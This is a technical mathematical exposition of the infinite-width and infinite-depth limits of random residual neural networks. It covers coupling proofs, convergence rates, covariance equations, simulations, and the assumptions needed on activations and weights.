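$$\mathbb{E}(S_s-\tilde S_s)^2 \le \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\|\varphi(X_s)-\varphi(\tilde X_s)\|^2 \le \frac{\lambda^2}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{E}|X_s^j-\tilde X_s^j|^2 = \lambda^2\Delta_s .$$

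The integral of $(\tilde S_s-\sigma_s)^2$ is the sampling term. It would be there even if every neuron agreed with its copy, because an average of $n$ draws differs from its expectation. Since $\tilde S_s^2$ is an average of independent variables with mean $\sigma_s^2$, its variance is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\varphi(\tilde X_s)^2)/n$. To pass from squares to square roots, we write $\tilde S_s - \sigma_s = (\tilde S_s^2-\sigma_s^2)/(\tilde S_s+\sigma_s)$ and drop $\tilde S_s$ from the denominator. Hence

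$$\mathbb{E}(\tilde S_s-\sigma_s)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\varphi(\tilde X_s)^2\big)}{n\,\sigma_s^2}.$$

This step requires the volatility to be bounded away from zero, which holds because the variance of $\tilde X$ never falls below its starting value. Without this lower bound, the inequality $(\sqrt x-\sqrt y)^2 \le |x-y|$ would still give a bound, but only of order $n^{-1/2}$.

Putting the two estimates together, we have

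$$\Delta_t \le 2\lambda^2\int_0^t \Delta_s\,ds + \frac2n\int_0^t \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\varphi(\tilde X_s)^2\big)}{\sigma_s^2}\,ds .$$

The error appears on both sides, because neurons that have drifted from their copies distort the volatility, which makes them drift further. Gronwall's inequality limits this feedback. If $\Delta_t \le A + k\int_0^t\Delta_s\,ds$ at all times up to $T$, then $\Delta_t \le A e^{kt}$. Therefore

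$$\Delta_t \le \frac{2e^{2\lambda^2 t}}{n}\int_0^t \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\varphi(\tilde X_s)^2\big)}{\sigma_s^2}\,ds ,$$

which is of order $1/n$. The feedback multiplies the error by at most $e^{2\lambda^2 t}$, however wide the network is. This is why the weak dependence that each layer adds cannot build up enough to spoil the averages. By Doob's inequality, the expected largest squared gap up to time $t$ is at most $4\Delta_t$, so the bound holds for whole paths as well.

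Propagation of chaos follows. For $k$ neurons, the expected total squared gap to $k$ independent copies is at most $4k\Delta_t$. This bound tends to zero as the width $n$ grows, whether $k$ is fixed or grows with $n$ such that $k/n \to 0$.

For the ReLU with $\|a\|^2 = d$, every term in the bound can be computed explicitly. The variance of $\varphi(\tilde X_s)^2$ is $\tfrac54v(s)^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ is $\tfrac12v(s)$, so their ratio is $\tfrac52v(s)$, and the mean squared gap at the last layer is below $48/n$.

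Hayou first obtained a weaker rate, $n^{-2/5}$, from a general theorem of Jourdain, Méléard and Woyczynski, which covers any volatility that is Lipschitz in the empirical measure with respect to the Wasserstein distance. In this network the volatility depends on the measure only through the average of $\varphi^2$, and the variance of an average is easy to compute. Hayou and Yang used this to improve the rate to $n^{-1}$ for the ReLU. At width 10,000, leaving constants aside, the typical gap between a neuron and its copy falls from 0.16 to 0.01. Their sampling step is a little longer than the one above because they use a concentration inequality to show that the probability of $\tilde S_s^2$ falling below half its mean is exponentially small in $n$. The shorter version, in which $\tilde S_s$ drops out of the denominator, comes from *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*.

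### A linear network, solved exactly

With $\varphi(x)=x$ we can compute the error instead of bounding it. The squared volatility is now the mean square of the neurons, $q_t = \|X_t\|^2/n$. Itô's lemma gives $d(X^i)^2 = 2X^i\sqrt{q}\,dB^i + q\,dt$ for each neuron, and averaging over the neurons gives

$$dq = q\,dt + \frac{2\sqrt q}{n}\sum_i X^i\,dB^i .$$

Over a short time $dt$, the sum has variance $\|X\|^2dt = nq\,dt$. It therefore equals $\sqrt{nq}\,d\beta$ for a one-dimensional Brownian motion $\beta$, and the equation closes:

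$$dq = q\,dt + \frac{2}{\sqrt n}\,q\,d\beta, \qquad q_t = q_0\exp\Big(\big(1-\tfrac2n\big)t + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt n}\beta_t\Big).$$

The solution agrees with Hayou's formula for the length $\|X_t\|$ in this case. All the randomness in the volatility comes from the $\beta$ term, whose coefficient shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. At infinite width only $dq = q\,dt$ remains, so $q_t = q_0e^t$.

For a fixed $q_0$, the mean of $q_t$ is $q_0e^t$ at every width $n$. The variance of $q_t$ divided by its squared mean is $e^{4t/n}-1$, so at $t=1$ the standard deviation is about 20% of the mean at width 100 and 2% at width 10,000.

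The example also gives exact values for single neurons and pairs. With Gaussian input weights, the direction of $X_t$ is uniform on the sphere and independent of its length. It follows that the kurtosis of a neuron, the ratio $\mathbb{E}[X^4]/\mathbb{E}[X^2]^2$, is $3e^{4t/n}$, where a Gaussian has 3. The squares of two neurons have correlation $(e^{4t/n}-1)/(3e^{4t/n}-1)$. The values at $t=1$ are:

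| Width | Relative spread of $q$, for fixed $q_0$ | Kurtosis of a neuron | Correlation of two neurons' squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111% | 6.68 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 29% | 3.25 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 20% | 3.12 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 9% | 3.02 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 3.00 | 0.0002 |

We can also test how good the coupling bound is. With $\|a\|^2=d$, the limiting volatility is $e^{s/2}$, and the formula for $q$ gives

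$$\mathbb{E}\big(\sqrt{q_s}-e^{s/2}\big)^2 \approx \frac{e^s}{n}\Big(\frac12+s\Big).$$

The $\tfrac12$ comes from the random starting value $q_0$, and the $s$ comes from the noise that builds up along the network. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives a mean squared gap of about $1.86/n$ between a neuron and its copy at the last layer. The general bound is $51/n$, so its $1/n$ rate is the best possible for this coupling, but its constant is about 27 times too large. At width 100, the typical gap is 0.14, while the neuron itself has a standard deviation of 1.65.

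### The ReLU limit and a misprinted variance

Since the ReLU keeps half of the mean square, the variance equation becomes $dv/dt = v/2$. The limiting neuron therefore satisfies

$$d\tilde X_t = \frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{2d}}\,e^{t/4}\,dB_t, \qquad \tilde X_t \sim \mathcal N\Big(0, \frac{\|a\|^2}{d}\,e^{t/2}\Big).$$

Its standard deviation grows by a factor of $e^{1/4}\approx1.28$ between the first layer and the last.

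Readers will also find a different variance in the original papers. Hayou gives it as $(\|a\|^2/d)\,e^{t/2}$ in Theorem 2, where depth goes to infinity before width, and as $(\|a\|^2/d)\,e^t$ in Theorem 3, where width goes first. If both were right, the order of the limits would matter a good deal, since the variance would grow by a factor of 1.65 between $t=0$ and $t=1$ in the first case and 2.72 in the second.

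The $e^t$ is a mistake and should be $e^{t/2}$. In the discussion after Theorem 3, Hayou writes that the order does not affect the limiting distribution and gives the common variance as proportional to $e^{t/2}$. The error comes from the proof in the appendix, which uses the variance equation for the identity activation, $q' = q$, instead of the one for the ReLU, $q' = q/2$. The finite-depth factor $(1+1/(2L))^{tL}$ confirms the correction, because it approaches $e^{t/2}$ as $L$ grows. The same error affects the growth factor for the length of $\varphi(Y)$ in Theorem 3, which should be $e^{t/4}$ instead of $e^{t/2}$. Hayou and Yang state the correct variance in their main text. Their appendix repeats the theorem with $e^t$, but the proof there ends with $e^{t/2}$.

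### Why the order of the limits does not matter

The coupling proof starts from a network of infinite depth. For an actual network, we must also bound the error from having finitely many layers, and a bound at fixed width is not enough. For example, an error of size $n/L$, where $n$ is the width and $L$ the depth, would vanish if the depth went to infinity before the width, but it would equal 1 in every network whose depth equals its width. To show that the two limits commute, we must rule out such behaviour.

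Hayou and Yang rule it out by following the constant in a textbook theorem on Euler schemes. The theorem bounds the squared distance between two vectors with $n$ coordinates, so its constant has to grow with $n$. They check that it grows only in proportion to $n$. Dividing by $n$ then gives

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{t\le1}\big\|X_t-\bar X_{\lfloor tL\rfloor}\big\|^2 \le \frac{C}{L},$$

where $\bar X$ is the Euler scheme, which has the same law as the network, and $C$ does not depend on the width.

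This works because of the stability estimate in the coupling proof. When every neuron moves a little, the volatility changes by at most $\lambda$ times the root mean square of the movements. We can therefore apply Gronwall's argument to per-neuron averages and get a bound that doesn't depend on the width. For the ReLU with $\|a\|^2=d$, the mean squared gap at the last layer is at most $e^3/L\approx20/L$. In the same case, the constant that Hayou and Yang take from the textbook theorem is about $6\times10^{13}$, which is enough for the proof but too large to be a useful numerical guarantee.

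Adding the depth error and the width error gives their main theorem for a single input. Let $\mu^t_{n,L}$ be the law of one neuron in layer $\lfloor tL\rfloor$ of a ReLU network. Then its Wasserstein distance to the Gaussian limit satisfies

$$\sup_{t\in[0,1]} \mathcal W_1\Big(\mu^t_{n,L},\ \mathcal N\big(0,\tfrac{\|a\|^2}{d}e^{t/2}\big)\Big) \le C\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\Big),$$

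with a constant that depends only on $\|a\|$ and $d$. The right-hand side tends to zero whenever both $n$ and $L$ grow, whether one after the other, in proportion, or with one far ahead. With the explicit constants above, the distance at the last layer is at most $6.9/\sqrt n+4.5/\sqrt L$.

One can also take the width to infinity first. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* contains a coupling proof for a network with finitely many layers, where sums over layers replace the integrals. Each layer multiplies the accumulated error by at most $1+C/L$, and since $(1+C/L)^L\le e^C$, the resulting bound of order $1/n$ holds uniformly in depth. The infinite-width limit leaves a one-dimensional Euler scheme, which adds an error of order $1/L$. Together, these estimates bound the squared distance by $C(1/n+1/L)$, the same rate as before, and the proof allows any Lipschitz activation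 function. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the errors measured before training fell consistently with this rate.

The width and depth limits commute for residual networks with the factor $1/\sqrt L$, but not for wide random networks in general. Hayou and Yang also simulated plain ReLU networks, in which each layer replaces the hidden state, at a depth of 500. A neuron in the last layer was nearly Gaussian at width 10,000 but had heavy tails at width 500. In a plain network, each layer changes the volatility by a random relative amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, and over $L$ layers these changes add up to order $\sqrt{L/n}$. In the residual network, the change per layer is of order $(nL)^{-1/2}$, so the total stays of order $n^{-1/2}$ however deep the network is.

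### Simulations, and why width matters more

To test the theorem, Hayou and Yang drew 10,000 residual networks at widths and depths of 5, 50 and 500. The input was a random vector with 30 coordinates, scaled so that $\|a\|^2=d$, which makes the predicted variance in the last layer $e^{1/2}\approx1.65$. They compared the histogram of the first neuron in that layer with the predicted Gaussian and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions.

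The fit improved as width and depth grew. At small widths the p-values were extremely small, so the neurons were clearly not Gaussian. At one network size, 500 by 500, Hayou and Yang plotted the density of the first neuron in every twentieth layer. The curves looked similar, as expected if the standard deviation grows by only 28% over the whole network.

Depth had a much weaker effect than width. At width 500, the test statistic was smaller for 500 layers than for 50. This difference is probably sampling noise, though Hayou and Yang read it as a sign that depth also improves the fit. At infinite width, the variance is 1.645 for 50 layers and 1.649 for infinitely many, and the cumulative distributions of the two Gaussians differ by at most 0.0003. With 10,000 draws, the statistic is typically about 0.009 even when the prediction is exactly right. Even a depth of 5 would shift the cumulative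 distribution by less than 0.003, so at large width this test can hardly detect the effect of depth.

Hayou and Yang explain the weak effect of depth using the same variances. If the width is much larger than the depth, a neuron is already close to Gaussian, and the number of layers affects only its variance. The factor $(1+1/(2L))^L$ is below $e^{1/2}$ by a relative difference of roughly $1/(8L)$, which is about 2% for 5 layers. They conjecture that the true bound has the form $C_1/\sqrt n+C_2/\sqrt L$, with $C_2$ much smaller than $C_1$.

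Greater width also reduces the depth error in the coupling. This error arises because the network holds its volatility constant during each layer. At finite width, the volatility also moves randomly within a layer, by an amount of order $(nL)^{-1/2}$ in the linear example. At infinite width, it is a smooth function of depth, so holding it constant for one layer introduces an error of only order $1/L$.

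Greater depth does not reduce the error from finite width. Among ReLU networks of width one, half leave the starting value unchanged at every depth, and the other half multiply it by a log-normal factor at infinite depth. If the starting value is a standard Gaussian, the mean square in the last layer is $(1+e)/2\approx1.86$, compared with 1.65 in the infinite-width limit, and adding layers does not bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian.

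The plots of neuron pairs by Hayou and Yang were too coarse to show the dependence that remains at width 500. This dependence is between the sizes of the neurons, which all tend to be large when the shared volatility happens to be high. Their values remain uncorrelated at every width, with an expected product of zero, because the updates of two neurons are independent with mean zero given the previous layer. At width 5, where the squares of two neurons have a correlation of 0.22 in the linear example, 10,000 draws would easily reveal the dependence.

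## What changes when several inputs pass through the same random weights?

For a single input, $n$ Brownian motions are enough to describe the noise, although every layer has $n^2$ random weights. This is because each weight matrix acts on only one vector, and only their product affects the output. A second input passes through the same matrices, so its noise depends on the noise of the first.

To describe both inputs at once, we can keep the whole matrix. Let $\mathbf W_t$ be an $n\times n$ matrix whose entries are independent Brownian motions. Its increment over a time $1/L$ has the same law as $\sqrt{n/L}\,W_l$, so the network is an Euler scheme for the pair of equations

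$$dX_t(a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,d\mathbf W_t\,\varphi(X_t(a)), \qquad dX_t(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,d\mathbf W_t\,\varphi(X_t(b)),$$

with starting values $W_{\text{in}}a$ and $W_{\text{in}}b$. Both inputs reach neuron $i$ through the same row of $\mathbf W_t$, whose entries are independent. As with the updates in a single layer, the covariance of the two noises over a short time $dt$ is therefore

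$$\frac{\langle\varphi(X_t(a)),\,\varphi(X_t(b))\rangle}{n}\,dt .$$

For $b=a$ this is the squared volatility of the single-input equation. The noises of two different neurons have covariance zero, whichever inputs we compare.

Hayou writes the same system for $k$ inputs with fewer Brownian motions. Let $Z_t^i$ be the vector of neuron $i$'s values on all $k$ inputs, and let $G_t$ be the $k\times k$ matrix of the covariances above, one for each pair of inputs. Then

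$$dZ_t^i = G_t^{1/2}\,dB_t^i ,$$

where $B^1,\dots,B^n$ are independent $k$-dimensional Brownian motions and $G_t^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root. With two inputs and width 500, this takes 1,000 Brownian motions instead of 250,000, and the hidden states have the same joint law.

### One neuron, all inputs

The equation for $Z^i$ has the form of McKean's particle system, with vectors in place of numbers. All neurons share the matrix $G_t$, which is an average over neurons, and each has its own noise $B^i$. As the width grows, $G_t$ approaches a deterministic matrix and the vectors $Z^i$ become independent of one another. The coordinates inside each vector stay correlated, because the covariance of their noises tends to an expectation that is in general not zero. (The number of inputs stays fixed here; an average over a growing number of tokens can remain random.)

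The limiting vector solves

$$d\tilde Z_t = \big(\mathbb E\,\varphi(\tilde Z_t)\varphi(\tilde Z_t)^\top\big)^{1/2}\,dB_t .$$

Its volatility is again deterministic, so $\tilde Z_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero.

The coupling proof carries over almost line by line. For one input, the stability step used the fact that the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference. For several inputs, we arrange the activation vectors as the columns of an $n\times k$ matrix $\Phi$, so that $G=\Phi^\top\Phi/n$. If $\tilde\Phi$ is the corresponding matrix for the independent copies, a standard matrix inequality gives

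$$\big\|(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{1/2}-(\tilde\Phi^\top\tilde\Phi)^{1/2}\big\| \le \sqrt2\,\|\Phi-\tilde\Phi\| ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root of the sum of the squared entries. Gronwall's inequality then works as before. The mean squared gap between a neuron's vector and its independent copy is again of order $1/n$, unless the limiting covariance matrix is degenerate, as it is when an input appears twice.

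### The covariance equation

Since the limit is Gaussian with mean zero, its covariances determine its law at each depth. By Itô's lemma, $q_t(a,b)=\mathbb E[\tilde X_t(a)\tilde X_t(b)]$ satisfies

$$\frac{dq_t(a,b)}{dt} = \mathbb E\big[\varphi(\tilde X_t(a))\,\varphi(\tilde X_t(b))\big], \qquad q_0(a,b)=\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{d}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on $q_t(a,a)$, $q_t(b,b)$ and $q_t(a,b)$, so the three covariances form a closed system of ordinary differential equations. For the ReLU, the expectation has an explicit formula. If the two values have correlation $c$, it is $\tfrac12\sqrt{q_t(a,a)\,q_t(b,b)}\,f(c)$, with

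$$f(z) = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(z\arcsin z+\sqrt{1-z^2}\Big)+\frac z2 .$$

Both variances grow like $e^{t/2}$. Dividing the covariance by their geometric mean removes this growth and leaves one equation for the correlation:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{f(c)-c}{2}.$$

Because $f(1)=1$ and $f(c)>c$ for every $c<1$, two inputs always become more similar with depth, unless they already point in the same direction.

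Take two orthogonal inputs. Their correlation starts at 0, and a neuron's two starting values are independent. But the ReLU gives each a positive mean, about 0.4 standard deviations, so the product of the two activations also has a positive mean. The same weights multiply both activations, and the correlation initially grows at the rate $f(0)/2 = 1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$. For small $c$ the equation is close to

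$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac1{2\pi}-\frac c4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_t\approx\frac2\pi\big(1-e^{-t/4}\big),$$

which gives 0.14 at $t=1$. The full equation gives 0.141. The angle between the two hidden states has closed from 90 to about 82 degrees.

A starting correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.55, and one of 0.9 rises to 0.905. The correlation changes most for opposite inputs, $b=-a$, rising from $-1$ to about $-0.59$. A linear network would leave every correlation unchanged. With tanh, orthogonal inputs stay uncorrelated because the activations have mean zero.

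The factor $1/\sqrt L$ keeps these changes moderate. In a plain ReLU network of infinite width, with weights scaled to preserve the variance, each layer replaces the correlation $c$ with $f(c)$. For orthogonal inputs, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer and is above 0.999 after 500. Hayou and Yang say they study the covariance because a network whose hidden states are nearly the same for every input cannot separate the data, and its first gradient step makes almost no use of the data.

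### How fast the covariance converges

The network's own version of $q_t$ is the neural covariance, the inner product of the two hidden states divided by the width:

$$\hat q_t(a,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_l^i(a)\,Y_l^i(b), \qquad l=\lfloor tL\rfloor .$$

Its limit at infinite width was still an open question in Hayou's work on fixed-width networks. For ReLU networks and two different non-zero inputs, Hayou and Yang prove that

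$$\sup_{t\in[0,1]}\Big(\mathbb E\,|\hat q_t(a,b)-q_t(a,b)|^2\Big)^{1/2} \le C\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\Big),$$

where $C$ depends only on $\|a\|$, $\|b\|$ and $d$. They prove the same rate for the correlation, after showing that the lengths in its denominator are unlikely to be small.

Their proof applies the single-input coupling separately to $a$ and $b$, then incorrectly treats the products $\tilde X_t^i(a)\tilde X_t^i(b)$ as independent across neurons. The products are dependent because both processes take their noise from the finite network, where the correlation between a neuron's two noises is random and the same for all neurons. Coupling the whole vector $Z^i$ fixes this step, because the copies then have noises that are independent across neurons and have a deterministic covariance.

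*Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) gives a different proof that avoids stochastic calculus and improves the rate to $n^{-1/2}+L^{-1}$. The proof takes the width to infinity first. At infinite width and finite depth, the covariance is already deterministic and follows a layer-to-layer recursion that is nearly an Euler scheme for the differential equation. Without noise, such a scheme has an error of order $1/L$ instead of $1/\sqrt L$. For orthogonal inputs, the recursion gives a final correlation of 0.132 with 5 layers and 0.140 with 50, against 0.141 in the limit. Hayou's theorem excludes inputs that are exactly orthogonal, but only because it writes the equation with $f(c)/c$, which is undefined at $c=0$. The form used above is defined there.

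The same paper allows a different factor $\alpha_{l,L}$ in each layer in place of $1/\sqrt L$. If the squares of the factors add up to 1, the covariance after layer $l$ is close to the solution $q$ at time $\alpha_{1,L}^2+\dots+\alpha_{l,L}^2$. A layer with twice the factor thus covers four times as much time. The error is at most of order $n^{-1/2}+h_L+Lh_L^2$, where $h_L$ is the largest squared factor, so the bound tends to zero only if $h_L$ shrinks faster than $L^{-1/2}$. Equal factors minimise the part of the bound that depends on depth.

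### The two-input experiments

Hayou and Yang tested the covariance equation at widths and depths of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, with 100 simulated networks for each combination. They compared the average neural covariance at each depth with a numerical solution of the equation. The match improved clearly with width. Depth had less effect, although at width 5,000 the error was smaller for 5,000 layers than for 5.

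Their choice of inputs makes this a better test of the variances than of $f$. They drew the coordinates of each input uniformly between 0 and 1 and scaled the vector as in their single-input tests. Two such vectors have a correlation of about 0.75. The equation predicts that the covariance rises from 0.75 to 1.27, but it would reach 1.24 even if the correlation stayed constant. At the last layer, the covariance varies between networks of width 5,000 by very roughly 0.05, so an average over 100 networks is accurate to about 0.005, enough to detect the 0.03 difference. At width 50, the average is accurate only to about 0.05. Stopping at 5 layers also shifts the covariance by about 0.03, which explains why the effect of depth appeared only in very wide networks.

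In an earlier experiment, Hayou plotted ten paths of the correlation, with different starting values, for networks of width 20 and depth 200. The paths fluctuated, but none collapsed to a fixed value. At this width, the fluctuations are larger than the predicted drift. For orthogonal inputs, the random input matrix alone gives the first hidden states a correlation with standard deviation 0.22, while the predicted rise over the whole network is 0.14.

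### When the input is a path

The convergence of the covariance also determines the joint law of the network's outputs. Suppose the output is $\langle\psi, Y_L(a)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a random vector with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$. For fixed hidden states, the outputs on several inputs are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances equal the neural covariances. Once the neural covariances become deterministic in the infinite-width limit, the random network is a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel, which gives the covariance for each pair of inputs, is $q_1(a,b)$.

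Muça Cirone and colleagues extend this to inputs that are themselves functions of time, such as a recording from several sensors. Their controlled residual network reads a path $x$ with $d$ coordinates step by step. Leaving out the biases, and with equal time steps, its update is

$$Y_l = Y_{l-1}+\sum_{j=1}^d A_l^j\,\varphi(Y_{l-1})\,\big(x^j_{l/L}-x^j_{(l-1)/L}\big).$$

Each coordinate of the path has its own matrix in each layer, with independent Gaussian entries of variance $L/n$. The large variance compensates for the small increments of the path. For a path with the single coordinate $x_t=t$, the update reduces to that of the ordinary residual network. The path affects the hidden state only through its increments. The initial hidden state is random and the same for all paths, and we take its coordinates to have variance 1.

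At fixed width and infinite depth, the hidden state solves

$$dX_t(x) = \frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^d \dot x_t^j\,d\mathbf W_t^j\,\varphi(X_t(x)),$$

where $\dot x_t$ is the velocity of the path and $\mathbf W^1,\dots,\mathbf W^d$ are independent matrix-valued Brownian motions. Two paths $x$ and $y$ share all of these matrices. The covariance of the noises that reach one neuron is the one found earlier, multiplied by $\langle\dot x_t,\dot y_t\rangle$, and the limiting kernel satisfies

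$$\frac{d\kappa_t(x,y)}{dt} = \langle\dot x_t,\dot y_t\rangle\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\tilde X_t(x))\,\varphi(\tilde X_t(y))\big],\qquad \kappa_0(x,y)=1.$$

For the identity activation the solution is $\exp\big(\int_0^t\langle\dot x_s,\dot y_s\rangle ds\big)$.

Here depth can make inputs less correlated. Suppose one path moves at unit speed along the first coordinate and another along the second. The two paths use different matrices, so their noises are independent and the covariance between the paths stays at 1. In a ReLU network each variance grows to $e^{1/2}$, so the correlation falls from 1 to $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$. The network draws fresh matrices at every step, so the covariance also stays at 1 if two paths make the same movement at different times, one in the first half of the interval and the other in the second.

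Muça Cirone and colleagues prove that the output converges to a Gaussian process with kernel $\kappa_1$ when the width goes to infinity before the depth. The reverse order gives the same limit if $\varphi$ is Lipschitz with $\varphi(0)=0$ and the path's velocity changes by at most a constant times $\sqrt h$ over a time $h$. They prove this by bounding the depth error uniformly in the width. As Hayou points out, the theorem covers only limits taken one after the other, so it doesn't apply to networks whose depth equals their width, for example. The proof could probably be extended.

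They conjectured that a direct McKean–Vlasov argument, starting from the SDE at infinite depth, gives the limit as the width grows, as it does for ordinary residual networks, but they proved this only for the identity activation. The exchange theorem already gives the limit of the output, so the conjecture concerns the direct argument and the behaviour of individual neurons. No later paper seems to prove it for nonlinear activations. *Random Controlled Differential Equations* (Piatti, Cass and Turner, 2025) extends a related limit to much rougher paths, but only for the identity activation and for networks that reuse their matrices at every step.

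For finitely many paths with bounded velocity and a Lipschitz activation, however, the vector coupling seems to be enough. Each particle is the vector of one neuron's values on all the paths, and each entry of $G_t$ gains a factor $\langle\dot x_t,\dot y_t\rangle$. The entries of the new matrix are still inner products, now between vectors that list all the products $\varphi(X_t^i(x))\,\dot x_t^j$, so the same matrix inequality controls its square root. The mean squared gap to the independent copies is then at most of order $n^{-1/2}$, and of order $n^{-1}$ if the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting covariance matrix stays above a positive constant.

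## What must be assumed about the activation function, the weights and the time horizon?

If $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, the volatility for one input, $\|\varphi(x)\|/\sqrt n$, is a Lipschitz function of the hidden state $x$, even at states where it is zero. The stability step of the coupling proof and the bound on the depth error both use this. A Lipschitz activation also grows at most linearly, which keeps the hidden states finite and provides the fourth moments that the sampling step needs.

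### Growth and smoothness of the activation function

The limit can break down if $\varphi$ grows faster than linearly. For example, if $\varphi(x)=x^2$ and the starting variance is 1, the variance equation becomes $dv/dt=3v^2$. Its solution, $v(t)=1/(1-3t)$, reaches infinity a third of the way through the network.

Smoothness matters less. For one input at infinite depth, let $A_t=\int_0^t S_s^2\,ds$ be the variance accumulated up to time $t$, where $S$ is the shared volatility. If we use $A$ as the clock in place of depth, the neurons become independent Brownian motions $\beta^j$ started at $X_0^j$, and their interaction affects only how fast the clock runs. The clock reaches the value $A$ at depth

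$$t=\int_0^A\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\varphi\big(X_0^j+\beta_a^j\big)^2\Big)^{-1}da .$$

The bracket is an average of $n$ independent terms, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies, without Gronwall's inequality or a Lipschitz condition. For example, let $\varphi$ be the step function that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The stability step fails, because a tiny movement across zero changes $\varphi$ by 1. But the average still converges to 1/2, and the limiting variance is $v(0)+t/2$. For $\varphi(x)=x^2$ the bracket grows like $a^2$, so the integral stays finite as $A\to\infty$, and the equation blows up in finite time at every width of three or more. (In one or two dimensions, Brownian motion keeps returning and the integral diverges.)

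For one input, the coupling requires the Lipschitz condition, but the limit holds without it. This argument doesn't extend to several inputs, because a single time change cannot describe a matrix of covariances.

At fixed depth, weaker conditions are enough. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves the Gaussian limit of plain networks for any continuous activation with $|\varphi(x)|\le c+m|x|$, even if layer widths grow at very different rates. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) gives error bounds for a class of activations that includes some non-Lipschitz ones.

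The position of the activation also matters. If the ReLU comes after the matrix, the updates have positive means that add up, so the factor $1/\sqrt L$ is too large. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* proves that the mean hidden state then grows at least like $(1+c/\sqrt{Ln})^L$, with $c\approx0.4$ for the ReLU. This bound diverges only if depth outgrows width, but the actual growth is much faster. The root mean square of the neurons is at least their mean, and applying this inequality at every layer removes $n$ from the bound and gives $(1+c/\sqrt L)^L$. For 1,000 layers, this factor is about 280,000 at any width.

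### The square root of a covariance matrix

With $k$ inputs, the volatility is the matrix $G_t^{1/2}$, where $G_t$ is the covariance matrix of the noises. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero. For example, raising a number from 0 to 0.0001 raises its root from 0 to 0.01. The matrix square root has the same problem when the matrix is close to singular, meaning that it has an eigenvalue close to zero.

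The stability step avoids this problem because it compares the roots through the activation vectors themselves. The sampling step does not. There the law of large numbers controls the difference between $\tilde G$, computed from the independent copies, and its expectation $\bar G$, but the proof needs the difference between their roots. In general we only have

$$\big\|\tilde G^{1/2}-\bar G^{1/2}\big\|^2\le\sqrt k\,\big\|\tilde G-\bar G\big\| ,$$

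which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\bar G$ is at least $\kappa>0$, we also have

$$\big\|\tilde G^{1/2}-\bar G^{1/2}\big\|^2\le\frac1\kappa\,\big\|\tilde G-\bar G\big\|^2 ,$$

which restores the order $n^{-1}$. This non-degeneracy assumption plays the same role as the lower bound on the volatility for one input.

A small $\kappa$ can make the better rate useless at realistic widths. If two inputs to a ReLU network have hidden states with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue of $\bar G$ is 0.005, so $1/\kappa$ is about 200. Ignoring other constants, $200/n$ is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$ only for widths above 40,000.

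Another remedy is to avoid the square root altogether. *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) introduced it for training, where the covariance of the gradient noise is typically degenerate. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, apply it to random transformers, the networks behind language models, in which each token's update depends on the other tokens. Let $\xi_\theta(x)$ be the update that weights $\theta$ give to an input $x$, minus its mean, and let $\rho$ be the law of the weights. The noise is written as an integral over the weights,

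$$\int \xi_\theta(x)\,\mathcal W(d\theta,dt) .$$

Here $\mathcal W$ (a cylindrical Wiener process) assigns independent Brownian motions to separate regions of the space of weights, each with variance proportional to the region's probability under $\rho$. For two inputs $x$ and $y$, the noises have covariance $\int\xi_\theta(x)\xi_\theta(y)^\top\rho(d\theta)$ per unit of time, which is the correct one. Their difference has mean square

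$$\int\|\xi_\theta(x)-\xi_\theta(y)\|^2\,\rho(d\theta) .$$

For $\xi_W(x)=W\varphi(x)$ this is exactly $\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|^2$, which is at most $\lambda^2\|x-y\|^2$. No eigenvalue enters.

This form is especially useful when the inputs or tokens are the particles and the width is fixed. With more tokens than neurons, the matrix of inner products $G_t$ is always singular, so it cannot satisfy any non-degeneracy assumption. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device, a series $\sum_k\sigma_k(x)\,dB^k_t$ of fixed functions with independent Brownian motions. Neither form improves the sampling step above, which averages over the neurons' random values.

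### Mean, variance and independence of the weights

The entries of $W_l$ have variance $1/n$. If the variance were $n^{-\gamma}$ instead, the squared volatility would gain a factor $n^{1-\gamma}$, which tends to infinity as the width grows if $\gamma<1$ and to zero if $\gamma>1$.

The mean of the weight entries must be very close to zero. A mean of $1/n$ is too large, even though at width 10,000 it is only 1% of the standard deviation, because the means do not cancel. They add the average of $\varphi(Y_{l-1})$ to every neuron in every layer, and the hidden states of a ReLU network then grow roughly like $e^{\sqrt L}$, which for 1,000 layers is more than $10^{13}$. A mean of $1/(n\sqrt L)$ is small enough, and it adds the drift $\mathbb E\,\varphi(\tilde X_t)\,dt$ to the limiting equation.

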